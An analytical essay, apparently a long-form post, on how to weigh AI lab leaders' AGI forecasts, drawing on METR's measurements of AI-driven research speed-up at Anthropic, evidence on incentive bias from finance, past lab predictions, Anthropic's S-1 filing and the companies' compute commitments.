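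Yet the two groups largely agree about what AI can do today, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). They also similarly link the automation of their own jobs to higher unemployment. The researchers conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI's abilities rather than in their theories of the labour market.

Private information is one possible explanation for the gap. If Anthropic staff were thinking of unreleased models, they would probably rate today's AI more highly than the public does. They do report larger time savings: 59% say that a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. This difference may come partly from better internal tools and partly from the many Anthropic employees who write code, which AI is especially good at. Answers about people's own jobs are also hard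 to compare, because software engineers and nurses are forecasting when different work will be automated. The Nobel question is a fairer comparison, since everyone is forecasting the same event.

Staff may instead be better at extrapolating. Two people can agree on what AI can do now but disagree on how fast it is improving, and someone who has watched several generations of models arrive has good reason to expect another. But extrapolating doesn't require working at Anthropic. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expected rapid progress from outside the labs, years before METR's report.

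The remaining explanation is selection. AI companies attract people who already expect AGI soon, and those people may also be more willing to answer a survey about AI. Comparing new recruits with long-serving staff would help test this. If recruits already expect Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 when they join Anthropic, they didn't get that expectation from working there.

Selection and extrapolation probably explain most of the gap between insiders and the public. Most US adults have no reason to follow AI benchmarks, and the evidence for rapid progress was mostly public. The 91% figure certainly does not represent 1,334 independent observations of secret evidence.

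The gap between the labs and outside specialists is better evidence that insiders have private information. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the figure at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR then estimated an overall acceleration of roughly 2, and somewhat less for AI's share of it. These estimates may not all measure quite the same thing, but Anthropic, which had internal data, came closer to METR's figure than skilled outsiders who followed public models closely.

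### Feeling faster and being faster

Insiders' impressions of their own speed can differ from their data. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the developers thought that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but they had taken about 20% longer with it.

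When an interviewer brought up this result, Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous". He argued that a company under so much commercial pressure has no time to feel productive when it isn't. That's a weak argument, because pressure makes people care about their productivity without helping them measure it. A better defence would have been that the trial was out of date. The developers had used the AI tools of February to June 2025, and the conditions were unusually unfavourable to those tools because the developers were working on large codebases they already understood.

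METR's later data somewhat support Amodei's view but are inconclusive. In an experiment begun in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. It estimated that newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR itself considers these figures unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed the people who gained most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't properly time developers who ran several agents at once.

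Researchers can get around the refusals by giving every participant AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those assigned Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That gain comes on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already contributed. The pilot used a single task with a clear score, the kind on which AI tends to do best.

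Surveys are much easier to run than trials, but people's answers seem unreliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, which METR suspects is because they remembered its earlier findings. Looking back, respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the original trial, in which AI slowed down a different group of people.

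Anthropic has also relied on surveys like this, including in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that its models were not close to automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in the survey as a "no". METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it.

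A later survey of Anthropic staff suggested that Mythos made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic's leaders to say how large they themselves think the speed-up is, and says it would be better for a third party to run the surveys.

It is possible to estimate the speed-up without asking anyone how they feel. In July METR (2026) started from the fact that the average contributor at Anthropic was producing eight times as much code as before. Research involves more than code, so the gain in research is smaller. In the simplest version of METR's model, it is

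research speed-up = 8^β

where β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, the speed-up is 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. At a quarter of their time it is about 1.7, and at three-quarters about 4.8.

The full model must also include how easily extra code can replace other work, such as running more experiments instead of thinking harder about which one to run. An eightfold increase is close to the point (e², or about 7.4) where this hardly affects the answer. The calculation assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, but agents may write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

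Estimates of the speed-up are roughly 3 from code output in July (if half the work was coding), 4 from a staff survey, and 10 to 12 from Cotra's calculation and staff reports in the autumn. Better models may account for some of the increase. But someone can accept Amodei's claim that AI speeds up work at Anthropic and still have very little idea by how much, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on the size of the speed-up.

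### How publication shrinks the advantage

Once a company publishes its internal data, its leaders' statements become less informative. Before November, Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up AI research was evidence that it was. Anyone who has read METR's report already knows this and would expect him to say it.

Outsiders also now learn such things quickly. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published on 5 November, and OpenAI's November figures described October. On these measures, insiders are now weeks ahead. OpenAI says it wants to encourage a norm of disclosure, and that governments should require companies to track publicly how far they have automated their own research. Until governments require this, each company decides what to disclose and can stop at any time.

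What a company says publicly can also differ from what it believes. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The threshold mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already reached that threshold. The public version made progress sound slower than the private one did, so in this case the company was not hyping its progress.

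METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for thinking that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's, because METR accepted no payment (though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models for the work) and, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

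Outsiders can test released models, but these tests are becoming a poorer substitute for internal data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary.

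## How commercial incentives shape what lab leaders say

In August 2026 Anthropic publicly described its progress as slower than it privately estimated. Most critics of AI companies would not expect this. They usually complain that lab leaders exaggerate, and an early AGI date does help those leaders raise money. But lab leaders also have to win over recruits, customers, legislators and courts, and some of these audiences reward a later date or no date at all.

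| Incentive | Which way it pushes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Earlier | Investors pay more for a company if they expect enormous profits soon |
| Recruiting | Earlier | Researchers want to be there for the breakthrough |
| Selling to customers | Earlier, or towards a looser definition | A product sounds better if its maker calls it AGI |
| Shaping regulation | Either way | Urgency helps a leader who wants a rule, and distance helps one who doesn't |
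| Avoiding panic | Later, or towards smaller effects | People who fear for their jobs may turn against the company |
| Avoiding lawsuits | Later, or towards vagueness | Plaintiffs can quote a company's own forecasts |

The best date for raising money is near enough to excite investors but too far away for anyone to check before they invest. Someone who promised AGI in six months would soon have to produce it. A forecast of two to three years fits well, but a leader who sincerely expected AGI by then would say the same.

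Regulation can give lab leaders a reason to make AGI sound near or far away, depending on which rules they want. In January 2025 Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", and used this to argue for tighter limits on selling chips to China. Those limits would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A leader fighting a safety law has a reason to make AGI sound far away.

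Leaders can also reassure the public without predicting a later date for AGI. In December 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and that "it will matter much less". This keeps the early date that investors like without the upheaval that frightens other people. Listeners who correct only his date for commercial bias will miss this, because he changed what he means by AGI.

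Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Someone suing over harm from an AI system could use such statements to show a jury that the company's head had foreseen the harm.

### Sceptics with something to sell

People who give late dates for AGI have interests too. Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have cut off its access to new OpenAI technology once OpenAI declared it had reached AGI. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He may have been right, but Microsoft stood to lose from such a claim by OpenAI. An established company that sells software to businesses also has a reason to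 tell its customers that change will be gradual.

Founders of companies pursuing rival approaches need investors to believe that the leading approach will fail. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", argues that large language models won't reach human-level intelligence. His new company can't explain this opinion, because he said the same for years at Meta while it was spending heavily on language models. He deserves credit for that, as do lab leaders for views they held before they had anything to sell.

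### Bias that researchers have measured in finance

Nobody has measured how far incentives shift AGI dates. The closest evidence comes from finance, where forecasts come due every few months.

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of surveys of American finance chiefs. Each survey asked for a low and a high estimate of the S&P 500's return over the coming year, with a 1-in-10 chance that the actual return would be below the low estimate and a 1-in-10 chance that it would be above the high one. The actual return should therefore have fallen between the two 80% of the time, but across more than 13,300 forecasts it did so 36% of the time. If the errors were bell-shaped and the ranges centred correctly, the ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%.

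These executives had little to gain from giving a narrow range for the whole stock market, so their answers probably reflect overconfidence rather than incentives. A listener would have to correct for overconfidence even if a lab leader had no shares to sell. The executives who were most overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own companies, and their companies invested and borrowed more. The study doesn't show that executives are more overconfident than other people, since most groups give ranges that are too narrow.

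Stock analysts provide a better test of incentives. An investment bank that leads the sale of a company's shares to the public also employs analysts who advise people whether to buy them. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared these analysts with analysts at other banks, for companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the first month the rules let them publish, the lead bank's analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other banks. The shares they recommended later performed worse than those the other analysts recommended.

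Investors partly anticipated this. Share prices rose by about 2.7% when a conflicted analyst said "buy", roughly 60% of the 4.4% rise when an unconflicted one did. Judging by the later returns, investors still gave the conflicted advice too much weight.

Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols found in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (1998) that analysts whose employers had underwritten a company's stock offering gave more favorable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-term growth than other analysts did. Their forecasts of near-term earnings were generally no higher, probably because a company soon publishes its earnings and everyone can see who was wrong. An AGI date is much more like a long-term growth forecast. On this evidence, a listener should be more suspicious of a lab leader's date for AGI than of the same leader's forecast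 for next year's models.

### Predictions that have come due

Some predictions by lab leaders are now old enough to check. Elon Musk counts as a lab leader here because he runs the AI company xAI, although he made his robotaxi forecast as head of Tesla.

| Who and when | Words | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, December 2011 | "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years" | End of 2019 | About two and a half years late, on a generous reading |
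| Musk, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | None by then |
| Altman, March 2021 | In five years, "computer programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice" | March 2026 | Happened, and early |
| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed for the industry, disputed for Anthropic |

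Legg had defined his proto-AGI as a system that learns basic vision, hearing, movement and language and can solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato came close in May 2022. It was a single network that could chat, caption images, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it didn't process sound.

Musk's robotaxi forecast is the worst miss. Tesla first carried paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in a handful of cars with an employee on board to intervene. He had given himself at most 20 months, but launching a service far smaller than he had promised took 74. He had also predicted in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. His 2024 forecast about AI is harder to score because "smarter" is vague, but on any normal reading it failed. Even the Mythos preview that METR tested the following spring could reliably finish only tasks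 that take an expert about three hours, while plenty of people can manage a three-month project.

Amodei made his 90% forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said "the code" without suggesting that he meant only Anthropic's. In October 2025 he said that the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. But Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of the code merged into its codebase at more than 80%. That is compatible with 90%, but if Anthropic had passed 90% eight months earlier, it would presumably have given the higher figure.

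Still, anyone who dismissed Amodei's forecast and assumed that 2026 would look much like 2025 did worse than he did, because they missed almost the entire rise in AI-written code. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Flags Recursive AI Risks Amid IPO Filing* puts the AI-written share of Anthropic's code in the low single digits in early 2025 and dates the 80% figure to May 2026. Amodei correctly predicted that the share would soon rise sharply, but his timing was off by perhaps a year.

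Altman erred in the other direction, giving a date that was too late even though he was running a company that needed billions of dollars. In the same essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he expected AI companions within a decade and new scientific discoveries in "the decades after that", meaning after 2031. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that it has already begun to make biological discoveries with Claude, including a molecular machine that may be useful for gene editing.

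Four of the five predictions came true late or not at all, so the errors lean towards optimism. But five is a tiny sample, two of the predictions are Musk's, and people remember spectacular misses better than forecasts that came true. Musk also kept promising full self-driving within a year or so, year after year, as one would expect if he chose the date for its effect. Hassabis's AGI window, by contrast, shrank by more than the six months that passed between April and October 2026.

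### Whether lab leaders mean it

One way to test leaders' sincerity is to check what they said before they had a commercial interest in AGI. Legg wrote on his blog in December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, that for the previous ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in about 2025. After working through his probabilities more carefully, he kept 2025 as the most likely year and gave 2028 as the average. He repeated those figures in 2011, and in 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028.

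Legg made his forecast as a postdoctoral researcher, so the need to raise funding can't explain it. But the forecast may help explain why he founded an AI company, since the people who in 2009 expected AGI within 20 years were the most likely to start one. His consistency is also slightly worrying. Deep learning transformed the field between 2009 and 2023, yet his forecast didn't change, so it was either remarkably good to begin with or not very sensitive to evidence.

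Private messages are another test of whether lab leaders really expect AGI, because a leader who was only pretending would have no reason to do so in private. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of these messages public. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Brockman that the proposed company structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". This suggests they took the prospect of AGI seriously, since people don't usually quarrel about who will control something they privately regard as a marketing term.

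The messages are less helpful on dates, and some were themselves sales pitches. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, he was hoping for Musk's support. Brockman had no such audience for his diary, where he asked himself in a 2017 entry that came out in the case, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He evidently believed in AGI and also wanted to be rich, and it would be naive to assume one of those motives must be fake.

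Former employees who risked money to speak freely are even harder to accuse of salesmanship. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed that refusing would lose him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep them. He kept predicting that AGI would come soon, even though he no longer had any reason to promote OpenAI.

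His refusal is strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI and weaker evidence about AGI. He has since built an organisation that gets attention because of its early dates, so he now has interests of his own. Still, his case, Legg's blog posts and the OpenAI emails together make it hard to argue that the early dates are simply a lie told to investors. But sincere enthusiasts can be wrong, and these tests can't detect that.

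### Anthropic's share prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its business in a registration statement, and buyers can sue over a materially false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection for forward-looking statements, but not in initial public offerings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore a rare case of a lab describing the future of AI in a document that lawyers checked line by line.

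Anthropic makes bold claims in its S-1 filing. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's belief that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with greater effect than electricity or the internet. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its statement that its models write "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

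Anthropic's wording on pace is more guarded. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) includes the company's warning that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. Anthropic went further in an amended filing on 2 November, a week after the first. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the amended version says future models may "imminently" reach the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Anthropic also said it had not designated any current model as past that threshold.

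Anthropic may have been responding to METR's study of its pace, which was about to be published. But Anthropic's own private estimate had been close to the threshold since August, so it could have included the warning in the first version of the filing. Filing amendments before a share sale is normal, and buyers can sue only over the version in force when the sale goes ahead. Even so, legal liability evidently wasn't enough to make Anthropic disclose everything in the first version.

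None of these passages gives a year for AGI. In May, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told reporters there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The amended filing discusses what Anthropic would do if and when the technology allows this, but gives no probability or date.

The danger is played down as well. Mowshowitz complains that existential risk is mentioned only briefly and in the passive voice, and the sentence does begin "Concerns have been raised". Nolan recalls that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is a much stronger warning than that sentence gives.

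### Why the warnings are weak evidence

Journalists emphasized the length of Anthropic's risk section. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the filing for Meta's 2012 IPO. Much of the difference may reflect how lawyers write these documents now, since Mills also gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not considered a danger to humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

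Companies' lawyers include warnings freely because an unnecessary warning does almost no harm, while leaving one out can lose a lawsuit. Courts are also more forgiving of a failed forecast if specific warnings accompanied it. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers would include a warning about sudden acceleration with probability 0.95 if one were close, and 0.75 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the warning would raise a reader's probability that sudden acceleration is close from 20% to 24%. The word "imminently" deserves more weight than this, because it isn't standard language and a cautious lawyer would have been content with "in the future".

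Risk factors are also meant only to warn investors that they might lose money, as The State of AI observes, and the law is written as if the worst outcome were financial. Chakravorti similarly complains that Anthropic lists harms to the public only if they could become costs to the company, and that it doesn't mention deskilling. Nothing in this system requires a company to tell investors when its founders expect AGI.

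The optimistic statements are probably better evidence than the warnings, because exaggerated optimism carries a legal risk. Here too, liability depends mostly on whether the company was sincere. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, though a company can still be liable if it hides facts that undercut the opinion. Anthropic introduces its grandest claim with "We believe", so if AI transforms nothing, shareholders would have to show that the company didn't believe the claim or concealed reasons to doubt it.

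The filing's most useful statements are about the present. Whether Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's code is a matter of fact, and the company would be in legal trouble if its claim were false. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made the same claim in June without that liability, and added that AI capable of building its successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The filing kept the message after legal review, though without the numbers, which is evidence against the theory that Anthropic tells the public one story and its investors another.

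The founders also admit, in a statement Turner quotes, that limiting AI's harms is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company". They will keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders can't outvote them if they say something that hurts the share price, though the founders would still like the price to be high.

### How large the discount should be

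Apart from Musk's, the late predictions took between about 1.3 times as long as stated (Legg's) and more than twice as long (Amodei's, measured from his outer limit of six months to the 80% figure in May 2026). A reasonable correction for a lab leader's date is therefore to multiply the waiting time by about 1.3 to 2. For Hassabis's two to three years from October 2026, that gives roughly mid-2029 to late 2032. This rule is crude and based on very few cases, and it corrects for honest optimism as well as salesmanship because the two can't be separated in the record. The finance chiefs' results suggest widening the range further in both directions.

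Correcting for incentives still leaves Hassabis's forecast far from the LEAP superforecasters' median of 2047. His wait of two and a half years would have to be about eight times as long to reach that date. Even a delay like that of Musk's robotaxis, which was close to a factor of four, would move his forecast only to about 2036. Incentives alone can't explain the gap between Hassabis's forecast and 2047, so someone who believes in the later date needs reasons to do with the technology or the economy.

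Executives' dates seem to carry some information, so it wouldn't make sense to ignore them entirely. Altman gave dates that were too late when he was short of money, and Amodei, in his forecast about code, anticipated a huge change that most outsiders didn't expect. Investors in the 1990s gave advice from analysts with a plain financial conflict about 60% of the usual weight. That was too much, but a conflicted analyst's "buy" still carried some information.

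A reader who ignored everyone with a commercial interest would also have to ignore Nadella and LeCun, along with anyone who sells books or consultancy on the theme that AI is overrated. A better policy is to trust lab leaders more when they make specific predictions that can soon be checked, such as the share of code that AI will write by next summer, and to trust them least on dates that nobody can check until after shares in the lab have been sold.

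## Whether AI companies' spending matches their leaders' dates

A company that expects AGI in two years should buy far more compute than one that expects it in fifteen. Data centres take a year or two to build, so machines ordered today would start up about when the first company expects AGI, and could run it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google as giving its servers a useful life of about six years, so the second company would scrap the same machines years before it expected AGI.

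Spending is also credible evidence of what lab leaders believe, because a company that orders too much compute can go bankrupt. If they order only what any fast-growing business would, critics can reasonably ask whether they believe their own dates.

### Patel's question to Amodei

In February 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel of his 50/50 hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Yet he had also presented Anthropic as a more responsible buyer of compute than its competitors. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced $50 billion of American infrastructure in November 2025, while Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone. Patel said that a machine able to do everything a Nobel Prize winner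 can do would have a market worth trillions, so Anthropic should want the biggest data centre it could get.

Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology and much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. His argument went like this:

1. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, and at the start of 2026 it was running at roughly $10 billion a year.
2. Because data centres take one to two years to build, Anthropic had to decide in advance how much compute it would have in 2027.
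3. If tenfold growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To match it, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all.
4. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also fail if growth ran a year late, or at fivefold a year instead of tenfold.
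5. Even with the geniuses in the data centre, the trillions in revenue might take another year or two to arrive, and conceivably five. Large companies are slow to adopt software, and a new drug needs trials, approval and factories.

Anthropic therefore bought enough compute to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away if demand grew faster.

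The $800 billion case is the weakest part of this argument, because a company whose revenue had grown eightyfold in two years could probably borrow the missing $200 billion. In the other two cases, revenue would fall much further short of the $1 trillion bill. Fivefold growth would bring in $250 billion a year by the end of 2027, and a one-year delay would leave revenue at $100 billion.

Revenue since then suggests that Amodei was right to be careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up 47% on the quarter before. At that pace, revenue would be running at about $100 billion a year in the last quarter of 2026, in line with the tenfold curve. But 47% a quarter is only 4.7-fold a year, which would bring revenue to about $470 billion a year by the end of 2027. A company that had ordered $1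 trillion a year of compute would then be in serious trouble.

### Patel's objections

Patel answered that real geniuses wouldn't need customers, because they could start their own companies or do AI research if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to hire them. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would really achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded some gain, but not enough to justify the risk of ruin, and later added that each extra dollar of research compute buys less progress than the one before.

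This is the strongest of Patel's objections, and Amodei answers only part of it. An AI company whose models can do research will always have a use for more compute, but it has to pay for that compute in cash, and research doesn't bring in cash straight away. A company that already had AGI could raise the money easily. The danger comes in the year before AGI arrives, when the company owes money for the machines and has nothing extraordinary to show its lenders.

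Patel also argued that even on the slowest of Amodei's dates, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei replied with rough figures for the whole industry. He said the industry was building compute that would draw 10 to 15 gigawatts of power in 2026, and he expected that to triple each year, reaching about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. Each gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year. The industry would then be paying $1–1.5 trillion a year in 2028 and $3–4.5 trillion in 2029, which is roughly what Patel thought believers in AGI should spend. Patel pointed out that Anthropic's share might be only about $100 billion a year. Amodei said Patel's numbers were too small but wouldn't give better ones.

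The same figures show that the trillion-dollar order was never possible. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion a year pays for 67 to 100 gigawatts, and Amodei expected the whole industry to build only 30 to 40 in 2027. He made the same point about $10 trillion of compute, which he said "can't be produced". We therefore can't infer much about a company's beliefs from its failure to place an order that nobody could fill.

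Anthropic had also told investors it would become profitable in 2028. Patel found this odd because he thought the company should be putting every dollar into more compute at that point. Amodei said profit in this business mostly comes from misjudging demand. In his example, a company spends $100 billion on compute, uses half to serve customers who pay $150 billion, uses the other half for research, and makes $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the spare compute goes to research and the company may make a loss. If demand is higher, research gets less compute and profit rises.

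Patel thought that Amodei's purchases made sense for someone who believed trillions of dollars of revenue were ten years away. Amodei said that he didn't hold that view, and that he found it hard to imagine the trillions not arriving before 2030.

### A model of the purchase

A simple model shows why someone who expects AGI soon might still buy cautiously. Suppose a company has already ordered the compute it is almost certain to need and is considering one more unit. The extra unit earns 1 if demand turns out high and loses 2 if demand turns out low. The loss is bigger than the gain because it includes the risk of ruin. If the probability of high demand is p, then

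expected gain = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

This is positive only if p is more than two-thirds. Suppose a company is 60% sure of AGI and assumes that demand will be high if and only if AGI arrives. Its expected gain is 3 × 0.6 − 2 = −0.2, so it buys the smaller amount, even though it thinks AGI is more likely than not.

Amodei's stated beliefs fall well below the two-thirds threshold. If we assume a 70% chance that revenue follows AGI in time, his 50% hunch implies only a 35% chance that AGI will create high demand. Patel's puzzle depends on treating that hunch as a near-certainty.

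In the same model, a sceptic can buy more compute than the believer. A cloud company might give AGI a 10% chance, but put the probability of high demand at 0.9 if AGI comes and 0.7 if it doesn't, because ordinary AI products sell well. Its p is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72, so it buys the extra unit.

More generally, the probability a company needs before it buys is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Several things besides belief in AGI can move it:

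| Situation | Gain if demand is high | Loss if demand is low | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Ruin would be much worse | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Suppliers or lenders bear half the loss | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Without the unit, the company would lose 1 to a rival when demand is high | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Suppliers share the loss, and the rival is a threat | 2 | 1 | 33% |

The company that is 60% sure of AGI refuses the extra unit in the first two rows and buys it in the other three, though its belief about AGI is the same in all five. Outsiders see the purchase but not which row applies, so they learn only that the company's probability of AGI was above a threshold they have to guess.

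### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's commitments have grown so quickly that published totals soon go out of date. They came to roughly $800 billion in the prospectus of 26 October, according to Mowshowitz. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) takes its figure from the amendment of 2 November, and AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gives about $900.9 billion from the amendment of 10 November. Nearly all the money is for compute and infrastructure.

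EconoTimes reports that about half of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, $447.5 billion, is due through 2030, and nearly all the rest from 2031 to 2045. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals that don't fix an amount.

The table lists the largest contracts. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the chip lease entries are from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and the SpaceX total is from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

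| Supplier | Amount | Length | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | At least $121.3 billion | Multi-year | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Ten years for the main deal | The same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Multi-year | The same, or if Microsoft fails to deliver certain parts |
| Google chips, leased through Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five years | Anthropic can end some of its leases, and others depend on conditions |
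| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | In May, either side could leave on 90 days' notice |

Inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives the ten-year Amazon term. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the SpaceX notice period, but it describes the original deal of $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged that deal, perhaps on different terms.

These exits matter because a contract that a company can leave in three months is weak evidence that the company believes its leaders' dates. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The non-cancelable amount is a better measure of Anthropic's bet than the $900 billion in the headlines. Even the $900 billion, which runs to 2045, is less than one year of the purchase that Amodei said he couldn't risk.

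### OpenAI and the four big technology companies

OpenAI has no public prospectus, so figures for its spending come from leaks, suppliers and analysts, and they differ. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a higher target of $750 billion in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cites a company presentation from the same month that gives $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, though that figure covers infrastructure as well as compute.

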